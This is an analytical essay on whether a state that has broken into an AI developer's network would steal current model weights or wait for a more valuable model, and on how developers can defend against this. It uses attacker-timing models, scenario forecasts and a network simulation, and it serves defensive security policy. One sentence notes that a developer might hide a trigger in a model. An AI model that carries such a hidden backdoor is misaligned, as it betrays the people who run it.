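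Nobody knows how many AI developers states have infiltrated, but some of Volt Typhoon's footholds in other organisations went unnoticed for years. Many of the models most worth stealing date from 2026. A state that entered a developer's network at the start of the year could still be undetected, having stayed hidden for not much longer than the intruders in Littleton did.

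## Would a state wait to steal the most important model?

Volt Typhoon suggests that states keep access to important networks for years and use it only when it matters. If so, China could already have access to an American AI developer's network, but leave today's models alone and wait to copy the most important one once it exists. Security that only delays the theft of earlier models would then achieve little.

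The argument assumes that waiting is the thief's best choice. It can be, but a thief who waits gives up today's model and may lose access before a better one exists. An intruder who plans to disrupt a power grid in a war loses almost nothing by waiting, so Volt Typhoon's patience is weak evidence about how a thief would behave.

### Who makes the argument and who disputes it

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which discusses a government effort to build AI far more capable than people, describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party already has access to them. The known incidents at AI developers neither prove this nor rule it out.

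The idea that one theft would matter far more than the others is central to *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He thought that stealing the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 would do little for China without the methods behind them. He most feared that China would steal a model able to automate AI research just as such models were about to improve very rapidly, which could let China catch up even from far behind. He still wanted developers to start work on security immediately, because protection against a state would probably take many years to build.

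The same essay quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was downloading American AI research and code every night. If he is right, China is already using its access rather than waiting.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the thief's dilemma most directly. In its scenario, a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, builds increasingly capable models. By mid-2026, Chinese intelligence believes it can copy OpenBrain's weights, but "perhaps only once", because the company will notice and improve its security. Chinese leaders must either take the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk losing their chance. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple the pace at which OpenBrain improves its methods. Russia also tries to steal the model, but too late, and fails.

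The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, but it is a forecast written as a story, not evidence of what Chinese officials think. It also doesn't support the claim that early security is useless, since waiting works for China only because OpenBrain fails to improve its security quickly enough.

Brundage disputes a different part of the argument in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, which addresses people who think that developers cannot stop a capable state, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He grants that this view is reasonable, but argues that protection is sometimes worthwhile despite its drawbacks and that weights in particular are worth protecting.

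In his 2025 essay *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, Ryan Greenblatt expected almost the reverse of the held-access argument. He thought states would probably steal the early important models, including ones that could fully replace human experts, but would fail to steal the far stronger ones that followed, because developers would by then have much better security, built partly with the help of AI systems. If he is right, a state that waits to steal the most important model will find it better protected than the earlier ones.

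China may also want the most capable model less than the argument assumes. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that American companies were racing to build the most capable systems regardless of cost, while China seemed to be aiming for wide use by offering free models that are cheap to use and good enough for many purposes. He warned against assuming that Chinese leaders shared the American fixation on having the most advanced models. Chinese leaders also have reason to distrust a stolen model, because its developer might have hidden a trigger in it.

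But Lohn thought China's reasons to steal were growing. Leading models had begun to give their owners an advantage in hacking, and Anthropic had not made its Mythos model publicly available, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. AI companies also held lists of thousands of software flaws that their models had found and nobody had yet fixed. These are all reasons to steal now rather than in several years.

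### A model of when to use hidden access

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out mathematically when an attacker should wait. They considered someone who has a "resource" for exploiting a weakness in a particular target, such as an unknown software flaw or a cooperative employee. Using the resource may reveal it, but the target may also fix the weakness while the attacker waits. The model has five quantities:

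- **s**, the stakes: what the attacker would gain by using the resource now.
- **P**, the survival chance if unused: the probability that the resource will still work next period if the attacker leaves it alone. Axelrod and Iliev call this Persistence.
- **S**, the survival chance if used: the same probability if the attacker uses it now. They call this Stealth.
- **w**, the discount: what a gain of 1 in the next period is worth today. It is 0.9 if a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.
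- **V**, the value of holding the resource, before the attacker knows this period's stakes.

The attacker knows the current stakes and how often high or low stakes occur, but not when they will occur.

An attacker who uses the resource now gains s and has a chance S of keeping something worth V next period. The total is s + wSV. An attacker who holds back gains nothing now and expects wPV. Using the resource is at least as good as holding it when

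s + wSV ≥ wPV

and therefore when

s ≥ w(P − S)V.

P − S is how much using the resource raises the risk of losing it. If using it adds no risk, the right-hand side is zero and the attacker should use it whenever there is anything to gain. If using it almost always means losing it, but it is safe when left unused, the attacker should save it for a valuable occasion.

To apply the rule, the attacker also needs to know V, which depends on how they will behave later. Suppose they act whenever the stakes reach some threshold T. Let q be the probability that this happens in a given period, and G the average stakes when it does. Then

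V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

and solving for V gives

V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

The best threshold is the one that makes V largest.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrated this with a die. Each year the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. With w = 0.9 and S = 0.2, the formula gives these values of V for an access that is safe when left alone (P = 0.9) and one that is not (P = 0.5):

| Act when the die shows at least | V if P = 0.9 | V if P = 0.5 |
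|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 4.66 | **4.30** |
| 3 | 4.92 | 4.11 |
| 4 | **4.95** | 3.65 |
| 5 | 4.58 | 2.86 |
| 6 | 3.39 | 1.68 |

With P = 0.9, the attacker should act on a 4 or more. This agrees with the rule, because w(P − S)V is 0.9 × 0.7 × 4.95, or about 3.1, so a 3 is not quite enough. With P = 0.5, w(P − S)V is 0.9 × 0.3 × 4.30, or about 1.2, so the attacker should act on anything except a 1.

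Waiting gains the attacker little in either case. Compared with acting every year, it adds about 16% to the value when P is 0.9 and less than 1% when P is 0.5. Waiting too long can leave the attacker worse off. When P is 0.5, an attacker who holds out for a 6 gets well under half of the value they could have had.

Patience is worth more when the best occasions are far more valuable than ordinary ones. Axelrod and Iliev considered a die with faces worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With P = 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, the attacker should wait for a 16 or a 32. Of their results, this one best supports the argument about AI, since a model that could automate research might be worth many times as much as its predecessors. If the stakes never change, however, the attacker should act at once and as often as possible, as in their example of a criminal who exploits stolen credit card details.

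### How well the model fits real decisions

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to four cases. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, relied on four zero-days, any of which a software company might have fixed at any time. It was also hidden well enough to escape detection for 17 months. A low P and a fairly high S both favour early use, and its makers apparently used it as soon as they could. Iran's 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco was easy to detect, but the stakes were high because Iran wanted to show that it could respond to Stuxnet.

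The third case, Chinese industrial espionage, is the closest to the theft of an AI model. In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev asked why Chinese hackers were using their access when little was at stake, instead of saving it. They suggested that the hackers might have expected to lose the access soon anyway, or expected some victims not to notice for years.

In the fourth case, China acted when waiting was the better choice under the model. In September 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain, it halted exports of rare-earth materials, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. Japan released the captain within three days. China controlled 97% of the world's rare-earth exports at the time, but Japan, the United States and others responded to the halt by investing in production elsewhere. China therefore used up a powerful means of pressure that would probably have lasted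 for years.

These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because Axelrod and Iliev judged P and S after the events, partly from what the attackers had done. The rare-earths case also shows that a government may act sooner than is optimal under the model.

They offered a few measurements to suggest realistic values. Over three years, other people independently found only about 3–5% of the flaws that researchers had discovered in two popular web browsers, so P would be close to 1 for an attacker who knew of such a flaw. Attacks using zero-days lasted 312 days on average. Both figures are more than a decade old, and neither concerns stolen passwords, which a victim can change within hours.

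### Stealing today's model or waiting for a better one

AI models tend to improve over time, unlike rolls of a die, so a thief can expect a better one later. A simpler version of the calculation, with invented numbers, illustrates the choice between stealing now and waiting.

Suppose that today's model is worth 1 to a thief and that a later one will be worth k, valued from today so that no separate discount is necessary. P is the probability that untouched access will still work when the later model exists. S is the probability that it will still work if the thief copies today's model first. A thief who waits expects Pk. A thief who steals now and then tries again expects 1 + Sk. Waiting is better only if

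Pk > 1 + Sk, which means (P − S)k > 1.

The table sets k at 3 and varies the survival chances.

| Situation | P | S | Wait | Steal now and try again | Better for the thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer usually notices a theft | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.9 | Wait |
| The developer often misses a theft | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 | Steal now |
| As in the first row, but a thief who loses access has an even chance of getting back in | 0.9 | 0.65 | 2.7 | 2.95 | Steal now |
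| As in the first row, but a search before the later model has an even chance of removing the thief | 0.4 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.45 | Steal now |

For waiting to be the better choice, the later model must be worth more than twice as much as today's when S is 0.3, and more than five times as much when S is 0.6. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the later model is much better and stealing today's model would seriously endanger the second theft.

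The forecasts differ on how many chances a thief would get. *AI 2027* assumes perhaps one. Banerjee, in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, which he describes as a hastily written overview, also thought that a theft might lead developers to improve their security so much that the thief would have only one chance. But he would not be surprised if there were many, because security is hard.

A longer wait also increases the risk of losing access. A foothold with a 95% chance of surviving each month has only a 54% chance of surviving a year. Even if stealing today's model were certain to end the access, waiting a year would make sense only if the later model were worth almost twice as much as today's.

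The third row of the table shows why getting back in matters. Volt Typhoon has repeatedly broken into American networks since its exposure, and a thief who could do the same would have less reason to protect any single foothold. But the row assumes that getting back in is as easy after a theft as at any other time, and a developer that had just lost its weights would probably make it harder.

### How theft differs from disruption

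An attack on a port's computers in peacetime would bring China little benefit and might start a war. In the model's terms, the stakes are zero or negative until a crisis begins, so the attacker should wait, however likely it is to lose its access. The weights of an AI model, by contrast, are useful as soon as somebody can run them. A government with access to both a power company and an AI developer would therefore have good reason to treat them differently, and its patience at the power company would reveal little about its plans for the AI developer.

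Today's model may still be worth little to a thief. Banerjee thought frontier weights would have limited value if freely available models were only a couple of months behind. He saw more value in an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research. Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders in April 2026, so a stolen model might give China roughly that much of a head start. If today's model is worth little, k is larger and waiting is more attractive, but the developer also loses less if the thief steals it now.

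The size of the weights also favours waiting. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, puts them at roughly two terabytes. A developer may well notice a transfer of that size, so a state is less likely to keep its access after a first theft.

The same access would also let an intruder steal research secrets by reading researchers' messages every week, at little extra risk and without taking the weights. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal research secrets constantly while they prepare to steal the weights. A state with access to an AI developer would therefore probably be more active than Volt Typhoon was in the utilities, where it took little except passwords. Defenders would have more activity to find, although reading messages through an employee's account may look much like ordinary work.

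Theft is also easier to repeat than disruption. The victim of a power outage knows that something is wrong, even if finding the cause takes time, but a developer may not notice that a model has been copied, because the original stays in place. If the developer does not notice, the thief can return for the next model, so the prospect of a better one is no reason to wait.

AI developers change their systems quickly as well. A water company may keep the same control equipment for decades, but a developer regularly adds data centres, replaces software and reorganises the machines that hold its models, so access that works today may not lead to the place where next year's model is stored. Rapid growth also creates mistakes that a new intruder can exploit, so it probably reduces the value of an old foothold more than it keeps intruders out.

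Axelrod and Iliev predicted that if people searched harder for software flaws, each secret flaw would be less likely to last and attackers would use the ones they had sooner. AI models now do much of this searching. Lohn pointed out that installing the fixes is the difficult part, because some systems can't easily be restarted and some updates cause crashes. Attackers can study a published fix to learn how to attack organisations that have not installed it. AI may therefore reduce how long a flaw stays unknown while giving intruders more ways to return, and both effects weaken the case for waiting.

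A state that waits must also recognise the right model, which the developer may not have announced. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* describes such internal models as particularly valuable targets. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario, China knows which model to steal only because it has spies inside the company.

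There may be no single decisive model. If each model is only somewhat better than the last, k stays small and a state has little reason to wait for a particular one.

Only the size of the weights and the low value of some current models clearly favour waiting. Most thieves would do better to steal research secrets continuously and copy weights whenever a model is worth the risk. A state that expected only one chance, and a far more valuable model within months, could still reasonably wait for that model.

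### What a simulation of Volt Typhoon found

Axelrod and Iliev left out the defender's choices. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) includes them in a computer simulation where an attacker and a defender compete for control of a small network modelled on Volt Typhoon's targets. The network starts with ten devices, including three domain controllers. The attacker starts with control of 40% of the active devices, to represent footholds gained earlier. Each game lasts 30 steps.

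The defender can scan for intruders, clean or update machines, block connections, or restore the network to an earlier state. These measures use resources and can interrupt the network's useful work. Lanier and Vorobeychik used machine learning to search for a pair of strategies, one for each side, where neither side could gain much by changing its own strategy.

The defender scanned less often when the interrupted work was more valuable, when defensive measures cost more, and when the network was larger. In some games with high costs, the defender stopped defending altogether. This was sensible for the simulated organisation, which lost more from the interruption than it expected to save by defending.

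They also tested a fixed routine, with a scan every seven days and a full reset every 30. Against the strongest attacker, the routine held the attacker's score to 840, compared with 1,328 under the computed defence. But the defender scored −442 instead of −15, mostly because of the simulation's penalties for resets and lost work. When the attacker also had a zero-day, the routine did worse than the computed defence on both scores.

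AI developers have the features that led the simulated defender to scan less. Their computers do very valuable work, their networks are growing, and competitors benefit from every interruption. A developer that weighed only its own losses might therefore scan too rarely, since much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. A government could pay for scans or require them.

The simulation cannot show whether an attacker would wait, because it rewards the attacker at every step for each device under its control and includes no war or more valuable model to wait for. The exact scores also depend on point values that Lanier and Vorobeychik chose, and ten devices are a very small stand-in for a company with thousands. A better test of delayed theft would reward the attacker only near the end, for reaching one particular machine.

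### What developers can do before a major training run

Axelrod and Iliev warned defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low, because an attacker may be saving its best access. A year without signs of theft is therefore poor evidence that an AI developer's next model is safe. The company should search for old intrusions before it begins a major training run, while there is still nothing new to steal. It should look for unfamiliar logins and access rights as well as malware, and check records from long before the project began.

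The last row of the theft table shows how much a search could achieve, even one that works only half the time. Without the search, the thief waits and has an 80% chance of taking the later model. With it, the thief does better by stealing today's model first, and has only a 15% chance of still having access when the later model exists. The search makes the theft of today's model more likely, but that drawback is worth accepting if the later model matters much more.

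Better alarms alone can make a thief more likely to steal the more important model. Suppose a developer gets better at noticing thefts after they happen, so that S falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while P stays at 0.8. The thief now prefers to wait. The thief's total expected gain falls, but the chance of losing the more important model rises from 60% to 80%. An alarm that stops the copying before it finishes avoids this problem because it reduces what the thief gains from either model.

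Replacing credentials works best together with a search for intruders, because an intruder who still has a way in can copy the new passwords as they copied the old ones. Developers also have to replace the keys that programs use to identify themselves to each other and end sessions that are already open, since an intruder with either may not need a password. A good time to do all this is when the company moves to the computers on which it will train the new model, so that no password, key or session from the old system works on the new one.

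Isolating the weights protects them even when a search fails to find an intruder. If the new model sits on machines that the ordinary company network cannot reach, an intruder may keep an old foothold in that network for years without being able to get to the model. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on weight security, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that most work at AI laboratories does not require direct access to the full weights of a leading model. The strictest rules would therefore apply only to small groups.

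A model is much harder to isolate once people start using it. Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract sensitive information, including the weights. A model that automates research could stay off the public internet, but it would still have to run on many machines and exchange data with the researchers and programs it works with. Aschenbrenner wanted such models to be both trained and run in fully disconnected data centres.

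None of this stops a state from recruiting an employee or tampering with equipment. AI Frontiers described such operations as lasting years and combining hackers, spies and hardware specialists. A search of login records would not find a recruited employee who had not yet done anything wrong.

Developers also need to start improving their security early. Dean estimated that even with a great deal of help from advanced AI, a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to raise a company's protection of its weights from level 3 to level 5, the highest on RAND's scale. Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the necessary investment had to start at once. A developer that waits until it has trained the decisive model would leave that model without adequate protection for about a year.

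### When delay helps

All security against a determined state is partly a matter of delay. Dean defined each level of protection by whether it would very probably defeat an attempt to steal the weights in less than two months. To copy two terabytes in two months, a thief would need to send about three megabits a second without interruption. A developer that could keep any undetected leak slower than that would meet the standard for a model of that size, though a thief who compressed the weights could finish sooner.

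Two months can matter a lot if AI is improving quickly. If a stolen model would put China six months ahead of its own work, a two-month delay removes a third of the benefit. The developer may also finish a better model in that time, or find the intruder. Greenblatt expected that once countries had similar models, they would differ mainly in how much computing power they had and how quickly they could put a stolen model to use. A delay gives the original developer more time to use its own computing power first.

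Advocates of tighter security often measure its value by the lead it protects. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making very advanced AI safe, and a lead of one or two months would leave none. Anthropic, which would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, argued in 2026 that the United States and its allies might be able to gain a lead of 12 to 24 months. Its proposals concerned chips and distillation, but a single theft of model weights could erase a lead gained this way.

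Delaying the theft of earlier models can help for the same reason. *AI 2027* estimated that a stolen copy of Agent-1 would speed up China's AI research by nearly 50%. A thief who had to wait for such a model would reach the next stage later and with less experience running stolen weights. The delay also gives the developer time to finish the stronger protection a later model will need.

Delaying a theft does little if the thief is waiting for a later model and keeps its access in the meantime. A firewall update, for example, may keep out a new intruder but not one who already has an administrator's password. Limiting outgoing data, requiring two people to approve any copying, and keeping the weights on a separate network all hinder an intruder, no matter how long ago they got in. If a developer suspects that a state is already inside and waiting, these are the measures to put in place first.
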